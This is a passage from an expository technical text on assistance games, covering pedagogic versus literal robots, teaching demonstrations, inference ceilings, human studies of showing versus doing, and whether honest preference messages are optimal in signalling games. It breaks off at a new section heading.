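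In the paperclip game, though, assuming too low a $\beta$ loses more than assuming too high a one. If the human is an expert and the robot assumes $\beta = 0.2$, they earn 51.5 on average instead of 69. If the robot assumes an expert and the human's true $\beta$ is 0.3, the robot loses less than 0.4 on average compared with making 50 of each. This is because making 90 of one item in response to a worthless signal lowers the expected payoff only from 50 to 45, while ignoring an expert's signal lowers it by 17.5. Assuming more noise is therefore not a safe default for every robot, although it would be better in a game where wrong guesses were ruinous.

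### The best response to a robot that expects an expert

A robot that expects an expert answers two staples with 90 staples, two paperclips with 90 paperclips, and one of each with 50 of each. A human who knows this is really choosing between three totals:

$$92(1-\theta), \qquad 51, \qquad 92\theta.$$

Making one of each leads to a total of 51, which is the best total when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (0.446 and 0.554). An expert makes one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 1/2, and even then she is indifferent. At $\theta = 0.49$, she makes two staples, which leads to a total of 46.92 instead of 51.

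This is the proof of Theorem 3 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. If $\pi^E$ is the expert's strategy and $\text{br}(\pi)$ the best response to $\pi$, there are games in which

$$\text{br}(\text{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E.$$

So the best possible robot for expert users can give those users a reason to stop behaving like experts. According to the theorem, this happens in some games, but not necessarily all, if the human knows how the robot will respond.

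In the example, the human gains only through the robot's response to a signal, making one of each, that has probability zero under the expert model. Bayes' rule in its simple form can't handle such a signal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot infer that $\theta$ is 1/2. A robot that discarded the signal and kept its prior would also have a mean of 1/2 and make 50 of each, so the choice makes no difference here. It might matter in a game with a lopsided prior.

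If the robot accounts for the human's new strategy, its posterior means after her three signals are 41/184, 1/2 and 143/184, and the same three responses are still best. Each strategy is now a best response to the other, which Hadfield-Menell calls a pedagogic equilibrium. In this game, a robot that correctly expects the human to teach it has a more accurate belief than the literal robot but makes exactly the same things.

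The average gain from teaching is small. An expert earns 1.5 on her own turn on average and the robot earns 67.5, for a total of 69. With a teaching human the average total is

$$51 \cdot \frac{10}{92} + 2\int_{51/92}^{1} 92\,\theta \, d\theta = \frac{6373}{92} \approx 69.27.$$

That is an improvement of less than 0.4%. The teaching human acts differently from the expert in only 11% of cases, and in those cases she gains 2.5 on average and at most 5.

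A robot that could read $\theta$ directly would raise the average total to 69.28, so teaching achieves about 98% of the possible improvement. Almost all of the remaining gap is the reward the human gives up on her own turn by making one of each, which she would not need to do if the robot already knew $\theta$.

The game also has an equilibrium other than the teaching one. In it, the human makes two paperclips to ask for staples and two staples to ask for paperclips, the robot responds accordingly, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Lewis's signalling games have the same kind of reversed code, but here it lowers the total because the human spends her own turn making the item she likes less. The average total is 68.28. An expert and a robot that expects one average more, 69, although they aren't in equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell uses a different game to prove that a pedagogic equilibrium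 need not have the highest expected utility.

Under this reversed code, two staples imply a mean of 0.78, and the robot should make 90 paperclips. So the same signal can justify any of the robot's three actions, depending on which strategy the robot assumes the human is using.

### Instructive demonstrations in a grid world

Teaching may matter more than it does with paperclips, depending on how much an expert's behaviour fails to reveal about their utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task. The human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game while the robot's algorithm observes. The robot then starts from a random square and moves on its own.

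The reward of a square is a weighted sum of features, each of which peaks at a known location and fades with distance. The robot doesn't know the weights, so it infers them from the human's path using maximum-entropy IRL. This method assumes that the human acts noisily, and it looks for weights under which the expected features of a path match those of the observed one.

An expert in this task heads for the square with the highest reward and stays there. In one example with two areas of high reward, the robot learned where the best square was and little else. To generate a better demonstration, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the path

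$$\tau^H = \arg\max_\tau \; \phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the total of each feature along the path $\tau$, and $\phi_\theta$ is the average total the robot would expect from a human with the true weights. The first term rewards the human for doing the task well, the second penalises a path that would mislead the robot, and $\eta$ sets the balance between them. In the example, this path visited both areas of high reward, which improved the robot's estimate of the reward map.

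They drew 500 sets of weights for a version with 3 features and did the same for one with 10, and ran both kinds of demonstration on each. Their main measure was regret, the value that the robot loses by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages:

| | Regret, 3 features | Regret, 10 features | Error in rewards, 3 features | Error in rewards, 10 features |
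|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstration | 11.3 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| Instructive demonstration | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 13.3 |

Teaching removed 98% of the regret with 3 features and 73% with 10. With 10 features, the inferred rewards were nearly as far from the true ones after an instructive demonstration as after an expert one, but the robot acted far better after the instructive one because it had learned the parts of the reward that affect what to do. A designer who checked only the accuracy of the inferred rewards would have missed most of the benefit.

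These numbers make teaching look better than it is, for two reasons. First, regret counts only what the robot loses after the demonstration, not the reward the human gives up while demonstrating, whereas the paperclip game counts both. Second, the simulated human knows exactly which algorithm the robot runs and can calculate what the robot will expect, which few real users could do.

### The noise level the robot should assume

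A parameter, written $\lambda$ in the paper and $\beta$ in the thesis, sets how close to optimal the robot in the grid expects the human to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied this parameter while the human kept giving instructive demonstrations, and found that regret was lowest at intermediate values.

When this value is zero, the robot treats her path as unrelated to her preferences and learns nothing from it. She can't teach it, just as a human can't teach the paperclip robot that always makes 50 of each. When the value is very high, the robot expects only the optimal path. Many sets of weights share the same optimal path, so she can't show the robot which set is hers. If the robot expects some noise, small differences between paths become informative, so she has more distinct signals to send.

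The paperclip game shows this effect only for low values of the assumed $\beta$. With three signals and three answers, every value above 0.34 leads to the same behaviour, so a moderate value has no advantage over a high one.

The human in this experiment chose her path deliberately and without noise, but the robot did better when it wrongly assumed she was somewhat careless than when it wrongly assumed she was a perfect expert. The best value of $\lambda$ may therefore not match how often people make mistakes, because it also depends on how many different things that value lets them communicate.

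Behaviour that really is imperfect can be informative for a similar reason. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging into traffic under four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and the robot gained 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would sometimes leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the robot gained 0.70 units from her behaviour.

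Chan and colleagues also proved that in some choices between two actions, a Boltzmann human reveals everything about her reward while a perfectly rational human reveals nothing. The proof assumes that the robot knows the exact probability that she picks each action, which it can estimate only from many repeated choices. All of these gains also require the robot to have the right model of her errors.

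*Human irrationality* uses simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the robot's answer, and an experimenter who infers it from what people do or report has already assumed a human model. The same problem applies to most of this research.

A robot can learn less about a person's preferences if it makes weaker assumptions about how people err. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a human who is still learning what to do. The robot knows only that she has no regret in the long run, meaning that her average loss relative to the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero. In general, the robot can then recover only her preferred action in each state. If her choices also follow something like the Boltzmann formula, the paper bounds the error in the inferred reward, and the bound depends on how often she visits each state. The paper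 concedes that the formula isn't a realistic account of human limits, since a perfectly Boltzmann learner would already have to know exactly how much reward each action brings.

Noise is also a disadvantage for the human. Hadfield-Menell's thesis includes a simpler model in which the human labels the action she prefers in each situation, and the robot uses her labels to choose better than she does. The robot learns quickly from a nearly optimal human but can improve only a little on her choices. It can improve much more on a very noisy human's choices, but it needs many labels before it can help, and she can become less noisy only with more attention and effort.

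### Whether people demonstrate this way

There is some evidence that real people change their behaviour when they want to be understood. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments from 2016 in which online workers either did a task or showed someone else how to do it.

Their model of a teacher starts from an observer who expects an ordinary, noisy performance of the task. For each possible path $j$ and reward function $R$, the teacher works out how strongly the observer would come to believe in $R$ after seeing $j$, and prefers paths that make this belief stronger:

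$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

A higher $\alpha$ makes the teacher more selective. Unlike the human in the paperclip game, this teacher gives no separate weight to the path's own reward.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some goals had two equally short routes, one of which made it clear sooner which goal the person was heading for. Out of three trials per goal, people who were just doing the task took the clearer route 1.05 times on average, while those told to show a partner the goal took it 1.82 times, even though reaching the goal by either route would have revealed its location.

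The second experiment is closer to learning a utility. The grid had tiles of three colours, each of which could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, and the 58 participants knew which were which. People doing the task took efficient routes. People showing it wandered across several safe colours and often revisited squares, averaging 1.38 revisits compared with 0.10 for people doing it. Ho and colleagues gave the paths to a standard IRL algorithm that assumes the demonstrator is simply doing the task. It recovered the true rewards more accurately from people showing the task than from people doing it.

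This supports the prediction of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that people will depart from expert behaviour to teach, and it suggests that a literal robot can benefit even if its model of people doesn't include teaching. But the experiments leave out the sacrifice that makes the paperclip game a dilemma. Participants lost no points for taking detours over safe tiles, and the two groups earned about the same number of points. Those who were showing also believed that another person would watch them, and their bonus depended on how well that person did. The experiments therefore don't measure how much of their own reward people would give up to teach a machine.

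## Robots that expect to be taught

When someone says they ate some of the pizza, listeners assume that some is left, because a speaker who had finished it would have said so. The statement would still be true if none were left, so listeners are inferring more than its literal meaning. Linguists call this inference pragmatic, and Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) argue in *Communication in Action* that people interpret each other's actions in the same way. A pragmatic robot does this with the principal's behaviour. It assumes that she chose her action partly for what the robot would learn from it, and infers why she didn't choose a different one.

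### A ladder of four strategies

This reasoning could go on forever, with the human anticipating the robot, the robot anticipating that, and so on. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stop after four strategies, which they label H0, R1, H2 and R3, with H for the human and R for the robot. Each strategy after H0 responds to the one before it.

Three of the four use the value that the pair could earn if the robot also knew $\theta$:

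$$Q^O(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\,\big[\,r(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) + \gamma V^O(s'; \theta)\,\big]$$

Here $T$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and $V^O(s';\theta)$ is the highest total the pair can earn from $s'$ onwards when both know the goal. Using $V^O$ means assuming that the robot's uncertainty will be gone after the current step. This is usually too optimistic, though in some games it is exactly right.

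H0 is the noisy human of the earlier sections, who acts as if she were alone. $Q^{H0}$ is the value of an action when nobody will help her:

$$\pi^{H0}(a^H \mid s; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta^H Q^{H0}(s, a^H; \theta)\big)$$

R1 is the literal robot. It starts with a belief $b$, assumes that it is watching H0, and updates by Bayes' rule. It then tends to choose whatever has the highest expected value under the new belief, with some noise of its own:

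$$b^{R1}(\theta \mid a^H) \propto \pi^{H0}(a^H \mid s; \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

$$\pi^{R1}(a^R \mid s, a^H) \propto \exp\Big(\beta^R \sum_\theta b^{R1}(\theta \mid a^H)\, Q^O(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\Big)$$

H2 is the teaching human. She works out how R1 would respond to each of her possible actions and judges the action by the joint result:

$$Q^{H2}(s, b, a^H; \theta) = \sum_{a^R} \pi^{R1}(a^R \mid s, a^H)\, Q^O(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

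$$\pi^{H2}(a^H \mid s, b; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta^H Q^{H2}(s, b, a^H; \theta)\big)$$

R3 is the pragmatic robot. It updates its belief as R1 does, but with H2 as its human model, and then takes the best action without noise:

$$b^{R3}(\theta \mid a^H) \propto \pi^{H2}(a^H \mid s, b; \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

$$a^{R3} = \arg\max_{a^R} \sum_\theta b^{R3}(\theta \mid a^H)\, Q^O(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

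Only R3 runs in the real world. The other three are models it works through before acting. Stopping the hierarchy this early has some support from psychology, since Ho and colleagues cite earlier research in which the predictive power of such hierarchies came from the first few layers.

### The inference ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a block-building game to show what R1 can't learn. A human and a robot take turns to build one of two four-block shapes, and only the human knows which. She places the first block, which reveals nothing about the shape, and the robot puts the second on top of it. Each player then has one block left to place. The L shape needs one of these blocks on top and the other at the side, while the other, lower shape needs both at the side. Each correct placement earns the pair 1 point, and each wrong one loses them 1.

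Suppose she wants the low shape and puts her block at the side. A human working alone would do this with some probability $q$ if she wanted the low shape, and $q$ approaches 1 as she becomes more rational. If she wanted the L, she would need one block in each place and could start with either, so she would put the first at the side half the time, however rational she was. If $b$ is the robot's prior probability for the low shape, its posterior is therefore

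$$\frac{b\,q}{b\,q + \tfrac12(1-b)} \;\le\; \frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

Raising $\beta^H$ can bring the posterior closer to this limit but never past it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the limit an inference ceiling. Lazarski's undergraduate thesis, *One Step to Alignment* (2026), had proved it a few months earlier.

If the robot now believes in the low shape with probability $p$, putting another block at the side has an expected payoff of $2p$, and putting it on top has an expected payoff of $2(1-p)$. The robot will build the low shape only if $p$ is above 1/2, and the ceiling is above 1/2 only if $b$ is above 1/3. With a prior below 1/3, R1 puts the last block on top if she put hers at the side, and at the side if she put hers on top. Both make an L, so neither placement gets her the shape she wants.

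Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore call the literal robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that the human can't correct its course. The claim covers the two placements they analyze. They leave out moves such as putting a block far from the others, because these are exponentially less likely under either goal. They add that a robot that saw such a move would typically lose confidence and do nothing. So the human could probably stop the robot but couldn't tell it what to build.

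The same limit applies to any number of goals. Let $n(\theta)$ be the number of actions that are equally good, and best, for a lone human with goal $\theta$. As $\beta^H$ grows, R1's posterior for a goal under which the observed action $a$ is best approaches

$$\frac{b(\theta)/n(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta' :\, a \text{ is best under } \theta'} b(\theta')/n(\theta')}.$$

When the human acts, R1 shifts its belief towards goals that leave the human few good alternatives to that action. If every goal has the same set of best actions, as with the first block, the posterior equals the prior. R1 becomes certain of a goal only if no other goal with a positive prior makes the action optimal.

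The ceiling depends on an exact tie. If a lone builder of the L slightly preferred to start on top, a large enough $\beta^H$ would make a block at the side nearly conclusive evidence for the low shape. But the weaker her preference, the larger $\beta^H$ would have to be, so a robot that assumes realistic noise would still face nearly the same ceiling.

### How the pragmatic robot gets past it

When H2 wants the L, she prefers one of the two placements because R1 is more likely to make a mistake after the other. Suppose the prior for the low shape is 0.2 and $\beta^R = 1$. The numbers in the rest of this subsection follow from the formulas of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, who compute $Q^{H2}$ for an H0 who never errs.

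After a block at the side, R1's posterior for the low shape is 1/3, and R1 puts its own block at the side 34% of the time. After a block on top, R1 is certain that she wants the L, and wrongly puts its block on top only 12% of the time. The human's expected payoffs are then:

| Shape she wants | Her block at the side | Her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

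She should put her block at the side if she wants the low shape and on top if she wants the L. Each action is now best under only one goal, so a robot that expects H2 can tell the goals apart. If she puts her block at the side, R3's posterior for the low shape approaches 1 as $\beta^H$ grows, for any positive prior.

How fast it gets there depends on the prior:

| Prior for the low shape | Ceiling for R1 | R3, $\beta^H = 5$ | R3, $\beta^H = 10$ | R3, $\beta^H = 20$ |
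|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

With a prior of 0.1 and $\beta^H = 10$, even R3 would build the wrong shape. The human is guaranteed to be able to correct the robot from any starting belief only if she is perfectly rational.

The escape also depends on assuming that R1 makes mistakes. With a prior of 0.2, an R1 without noise would build the L whatever H2 did, so she would have no reason to prefer either placement. If R1 is only slightly noisy, her preference is tiny, and R3 must assume that she is extremely sensitive to it. To reach a posterior of 0.95 from a prior of 0.2, R3 needs a $\beta^H$ of about 10 when $\beta^R$ is 1, but about 1,700 when $\beta^R$ is 10, and no real person chooses that precisely.

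Still, the tiny preference only settles which action means what. Once the robot reads a block at the side as a request for the low shape and a block on top as a request for the L, sending the wrong signal loses her 2 points under either goal, so a person who knew the code would have good reason to follow it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the code to a Schelling focal point, a solution that people converge on because it stands out, such as noon for a meeting with no agreed time. This code stands out because it matches what a person would do alone.

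### When one round is enough

A game is action-separable at a given state and belief if it meets two conditions as both players approach perfect rationality. First, each goal has its own set of best actions for H2, and no two sets overlap. Second, signalling is free. For every goal $\theta$ and every action $a^H$ in its set,

$$\max_{a^R} Q^O(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = V^O(s; \theta),$$

so after the signal the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

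In such games, H2 and R3 form an optimal equilibrium, so the human and robot need no further rounds of anticipating each other. The human's first action reveals her goal without reducing the reward, so the pair achieves the full-information value, which no pair of strategies can exceed. Since both players receive the same reward, neither can gain by deviating alone.

The method for finding this equilibrium is called Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response. It works as follows:

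1. Find H0's best actions for each goal.
2. For each human action, compute R1's posterior and its noisy response.
3. For each goal, find the actions with the highest $Q^{H2}$.
4. Stop and report failure if two goals share one of these actions, or if one of them makes the full-information value unreachable.
5. Otherwise, return a table that matches actions to goals. The robot looks up the action it sees and behaves as if it had known that goal all along.

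The running time grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe this as comparable to the time needed to solve the problem when the robot already knows the goal.

The block game meets both conditions, but they are strict. An action can identify only one goal, so the human needs at least as many distinct actions as goals. The block game's two placements could not distinguish three target shapes. The paperclip game fails both conditions, since all the values of $\theta$ share three signals, and the most useful signal can reduce the human's reward on her own turn. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for later work the games in which an action narrows down the goals without identifying one.

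For their experiment, they computed both robots' posteriors in the block game over a range of priors and rationality levels. R1's curves flattened at $2b/(1+b)$, and R3's rose towards 1. This confirms the algebra, but no people took part, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone who wanted an L would think to start on top.

### Waiting as a signal

The idea of pairing a teaching human with a pragmatic robot is older than the ladder. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) based its solution of the assistance game on a psychological model of teaching by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths. In that model, a teacher picks examples that lead the learner to the right belief, and the learner knows the teacher is doing so. Fisac and colleagues changed the teacher's aim, so that the human wants the task done and informs the robot only as far as that helps.

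In their version the human sees the robot's action before choosing her own. Her strategy and the robot's update are

$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; \theta)\big)$$

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta)\, b(\theta).$$

The two formulas depend on each other, because the value $Q$ of her action depends on what the robot will believe afterwards, and that belief depends on $Q$. Fisac and colleagues look for a $Q$ and a belief update that satisfy both formulas, rather than building up from a literal starting point. They work backwards from the last step of the task.

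There may be several such pairs, as in Lewis's signalling games. A person could press a blue button to request a red object and a red button to request a blue one, if the robot interprets the buttons that way. Fisac and colleagues left open how the players should settle on one code. The ladder offers a way to do so in some games, because it starts from what a person would do alone, but it wouldn't help with the buttons if pressing them achieved nothing without the robot.

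In their example, a human in a kitchen wants soup, but the robot initially believes that she wants salad. Only salad contains spinach. On her second turn, she waits. A literal robot fails to work out from this what she wants. A pragmatic robot reasons that if she were trying to teach it that she wanted salad, she would have added spinach, so she must want soup. Her actions are the same in both cases, but only the pragmatic robot completes the recipe.

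With four possible recipes and no initial lean towards any of them, the two approaches cooked the right one this often:

| | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2.5$ | $\beta = 5$ | Perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human acts as if alone, literal robot | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Teaching human, pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

At $\beta = 2.5$, the teaching pair did about as well as a literal robot with a flawless expert. But both the human and the robot differ between the rows, so the table can't show which change helped.

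Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used a faster algorithm to study larger versions of the kitchen problem in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their simplest case, the human wants either a sandwich, made from one portion of meat and two of bread, or a soup, made from one portion of meat, one of bread and two of tomato. On each turn, she and the robot can each prepare one portion of an ingredient or nothing. The robot prepares meat first.

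A human who ignores the robot's uncertainty picks at random among the ingredients that suit her, which are all three if she wants soup, and meat or bread if she wants a sandwich. She therefore makes bread with probability 1/2 if she wants a sandwich and 1/3 if she wants soup. If she makes bread, a robot that initially considered the two meals equally likely now gives the sandwich a probability of 0.6. This is the same ceiling as in the block game, though it wasn't named until eight years later.

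In the optimal solution, she makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here it doesn't delay the sandwich, because the robot has made the meat and each of them can add a slice of bread next turn. Malik and colleagues explain that preparing an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot than waiting would. In their tests with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always made the right dish, while the literal approach failed up to half the time.

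They also separated the human's behaviour from the robot's assumption about it. With three ingredients and four recipes, the pair succeeded this often:

| Human's actual behaviour | Robot expects flawless teacher | Robot expects noisy teacher | Robot expects flawless expert | Robot expects noisy expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
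| Flawless expert | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy expert | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Most of the benefit comes from the human's teaching, rather than from the robot's expecting it. A robot that expects a flawless expert does as well as one that expects teaching when the human teaches, and expecting teaching helps little or not at all when she doesn't.

The block game gives a different result because the literal robot can't be taught. With a low enough prior, it builds the L whichever placement the human chooses. In the kitchen, the robot starts without a strong prior, and the human has an action that indicates each dish. Expecting to be taught therefore matters most when a robot that reads actions literally would do the same thing whatever the principal did.

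Expecting to be taught can also do harm if the principal isn't teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove that interpreting the human literally is more robust to a wrong model of the human. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot is still easier for the human to steer.

### Whether people teach robots

Malik and colleagues tried their two robots on 12 people, who cooked with a simulated partner over two turns. The researchers told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer". Across all tasks, the student robot did only marginally better (p = 0.08). It did clearly better when there were five possible recipes, but there was no difference with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 people preferred the student robot, though its label may have influenced them, and ten of the 12 participants had technical backgrounds.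 Many said they behaved much the same with both robots. One said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible with either robot.

In larger experiments on teaching, the audience is human. The people Ho and colleagues saw wandering in 2016 while showing a task may simply have been acting more randomly, so the 2020 paper tests this explanation on the coloured-tile task. Ho, Cushman and their co-authors fitted two models to each participant's behaviour. The first describes someone merely doing the task, with an adjustable noise level, and the second extends it to someone who also plans for what an observer will believe. The extended model didn't fit significantly better for people doing the task (p = 0.15), but the test decisively rejected the simpler model for people showing it (p below $10^{-39}$).

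They then gave 464 of these demonstrations to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. Some observers knew that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. Watching someone who was showing the task raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of about 1.5, while knowing about this intent raised them by a factor of only 1.14. This matches the simulated kitchen, where the human's teaching mattered more than the robot's expectation of being taught.

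In another experiment in the 2020 paper, participants had to show how certain tiles could make them jump. They lost one point for every step and ten for landing on a dangerous tile. The model of a demonstrator who plans for the observer's beliefs still predicted their behaviour best. Participants were teaching how the world works, not what they wanted, but the result suggests that people will keep teaching even when they lose something by doing so.

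But people don't always signal the way a model predicts. In the first 2016 experiment, one goal lay in a corner where the model predicted that showing and doing would look the same. People who were showing swerved towards it in an average of 0.83 of their three trials, compared with 0.26 for those who were just going there. Ho and colleagues suggest that the people showing were trying to signal that they were heading directly for the corner. A robot that used the model to interpret their movements would have missed this signal.

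Evidence about people who operate real assistive systems is less encouraging. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) found that users steer differently when they have help, although such systems usually assume they don't. In the study, 24 people steered a ball to pop bubbles on a screen with different amounts of help. With partial help, many stopped aiming precisely and just sent the ball towards a cluster of bubbles.

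In the condition with the most help, the ball moved entirely by itself, and the keys only gave the program evidence about which bubble the player wanted. This was an ideal opportunity to teach, yet ten of the 24 players said they pressed keys more or less at random, and eight said they gave very little input. The program was already popping more bubbles than they could, so they had little reason to teach it.

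In a second study, 30 passers-by used a robot arm to pick up a cup while its assistance pulled the arm towards the wrong places. They succeeded in 35% of their first four attempts, and everyone succeeded at least once in eight attempts. They could compensate for the robot's mistaken belief but couldn't correct it, because the cups weren't among the goals it could infer. Some also moved the arm to see how it would respond. A robot would have misread those movements if it had treated them as attempts at the task or as teaching.

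## Honesty, cost and conflicting interests in signalling games

Suppose the risotto app has three recipes, light, medium and rich, and three unlabelled buttons, red, green and blue. The cook knows which recipe she wants. The app knows only that 50% of cooks want the light one, 30% the medium one and 20% the rich one. It sees which button she presses and then makes a recipe. Both receive 1 if it is the one she wanted and 0 otherwise, and pressing a button costs nothing. As in Lewis's signalling games, their shared interest doesn't guarantee that they will understand each other.

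### Separating, pooling and partly pooling equilibria

Game theorists call the stable outcomes of such a game perfect Bayesian equilibria. As before, each strategy must be a best response to the other, and the receiver's belief after any message that some type sends must follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule. Benavoli and colleagues use a definition that also covers messages that no type sends. After such a message, the receiver must still have some belief about the sender's type and choose the best action under that belief.

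The button game has three kinds of equilibrium. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different message. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message, and in a partly pooling equilibrium, only some types share a message.

| Equilibrium | Light | Medium | Rich | App makes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating | red | green | blue | the recipe she wants | 1 |
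| Partly pooling | red | green | green | light after red, medium after green | 0.8 |
| Pooling | red | red | red | light | 0.5 |

In the partly pooling case nobody presses blue, so Bayes' rule does not constrain what the app believes after a blue press. If it believes the press came from a cook who wants the medium recipe, it makes that recipe, and a cook who wants the rich recipe gains nothing by pressing blue. If it believed instead that only a cook who wants the rich recipe would press blue, she would do so and the pair would reach the separating equilibrium. Likewise, the pooling equilibrium persists as long as the app makes the light recipe whatever the cook presses, because neither player can then do better by changing strategy alone.

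Even if the designer could exclude the two worse kinds, there would still be six separating codes, one for each way of matching buttons to recipes. Labels would help a great deal, because if the buttons read "light", "medium" and "rich", a cook and an app that both used English would probably settle on the obvious code. Labels also let the cook be honest or dishonest, which red and green buttons don't.

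### Is the honest message always best?

In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the human's message is a list of comparisons. For each pair of options $y$ and $z$, she can say that she prefers $y$, that she prefers $z$, or that she can't tell them apart, so $n$ pairs allow $3^n$ messages, exactly one of which is honest. They claim that the honest message is always her best action in an assistance game, a proposition they first stated in their February paper, and conclude that she has no incentive to deceive the robot.

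The proof uses the fact that the principal's message matters only when the robot decides by itself between a new option $x$ and the status quo $o$. Suppose $o$ is better for her. If a false message makes the robot rate $x$ higher, the robot will choose $x$, and she will be worse off.

This rules out lies that turn a correct estimate into a wrong one. It doesn't rule out lies that do the reverse, because the honest message may itself leave the robot with the wrong estimate. The following counterexample is original and appears in neither of their papers. There are three types of cook, and the right action pays 1:

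| Type | Probability | Honest answer | Wants | Payoff if all are honest | Payoff if B says "z" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | y | o | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | y | x | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | z | x | 1 | 1 |

Suppose $y$ is buttered toast, $z$ is toast with olive oil, $o$ is the usual risotto and $x$ is a new one with saffron. The robot hears only the cook's answer about toast and takes it literally. After "y", she is type A with probability 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89, so the robot makes the usual risotto. After "z", she must be type C, so it makes the new one. Type B prefers butter, as most people do, but unlike most of them she would enjoy the saffron. She gets 0 if she answers honestly and 1 if she claims to prefer oil. Her lie hurts nobody and raises the average payoff from 0.9 to 1.

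The robot now has a false belief about her toast but makes the right dinner. If it later learns what type B cooks do, it will take "z" to mean B or C with equal probability and "y" to mean A, and its response to each answer will still be best. So the lie is part of an equilibrium, while honesty isn't, because B would always abandon it. Once the robot understands the habit, "z" no longer deceives it, because it takes the answer to mean "make the new one".

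The same thing can happen in the butter example. Under the Gaussian-process prior used earlier, a robot told that 6.5 units of butter are better than 3.5 infers a 70% chance that 9 units are also better than 3.5. Suppose a cook usually uses 3.5 units, would prefer 6.5 and would hate 9. If the robot has to choose between 3.5 and 9 without asking her, her honest answer leads it to choose 9, so she would do better to say falsely that she prefers 3.5 to 6.5.

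### Why a free veto removes the problem, and when it doesn't

None of these cooks needs to lie if she makes the final decision. Suppose the robot proposes the saffron risotto, and the cook can accept or refuse it without error or cost. Type A refuses, B and C accept, and everyone gets a payoff of 1 whatever they said about toast. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring is always optimal for an uncertain robot with an errorless human. In that case their proposition is true, but only because the message no longer affects the payoff, so honesty does no better than lying.

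Even a small error rate brings back the incentive to lie. If the cook makes the wrong decision about a proposal 5% of the time, the robot still defers after "y", since 0.95 is more than 0.89. An honest type B then gets 0.95 on average. But if she says "z", the robot is certain that $x$ is right and makes it without asking, so she gets 1. If she errs 20% of the time, the robot no longer defers after "y", and she again gets 0 for being honest.

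A veto is also of limited use when the robot chooses what to propose, as it does in one part of the December paper. Suppose there are two new recipes and a usual dish worth 0 to everyone. Type A wants the first new recipe, and B and C want the second. After "y" the robot proposes the first. Type B can refuse it, but then she gets the usual dish, so she would again do better to say "z". Allowing a second proposal without penalty would solve this.

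Benavoli and colleagues themselves discuss an exception. A cook might truly enjoy $x$ more but know that she will misjudge it and choose $o$ if asked. They write that her best message would then make the robot favour $o$ too. This is hard to accept if the aim is her true utility, since a robot that correctly favoured $x$ and acted alone would serve her better. They expect honesty to be best in repeated games, where the errors average out, but leave the proof to later work.

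Type B also shows how the proposition fits with Theorem 3, according to which a human's best response to a robot that expects an expert may be to stop acting like one. An honest answer is equivalent to an expert demonstration, since it is what she would say if nothing depended on it. In the paperclip game, the misleading signal lowers the human's reward on her own turn by 0.02, while a false answer about toast doesn't directly lower her reward. The two results are consistent if the proposition is restricted to cases where the honest message is detailed enough to lead the robot to the right action for every type, or where the human can veto actions without error or loss of reward, which makes the message irrelevant.

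### When the sender and receiver want different things

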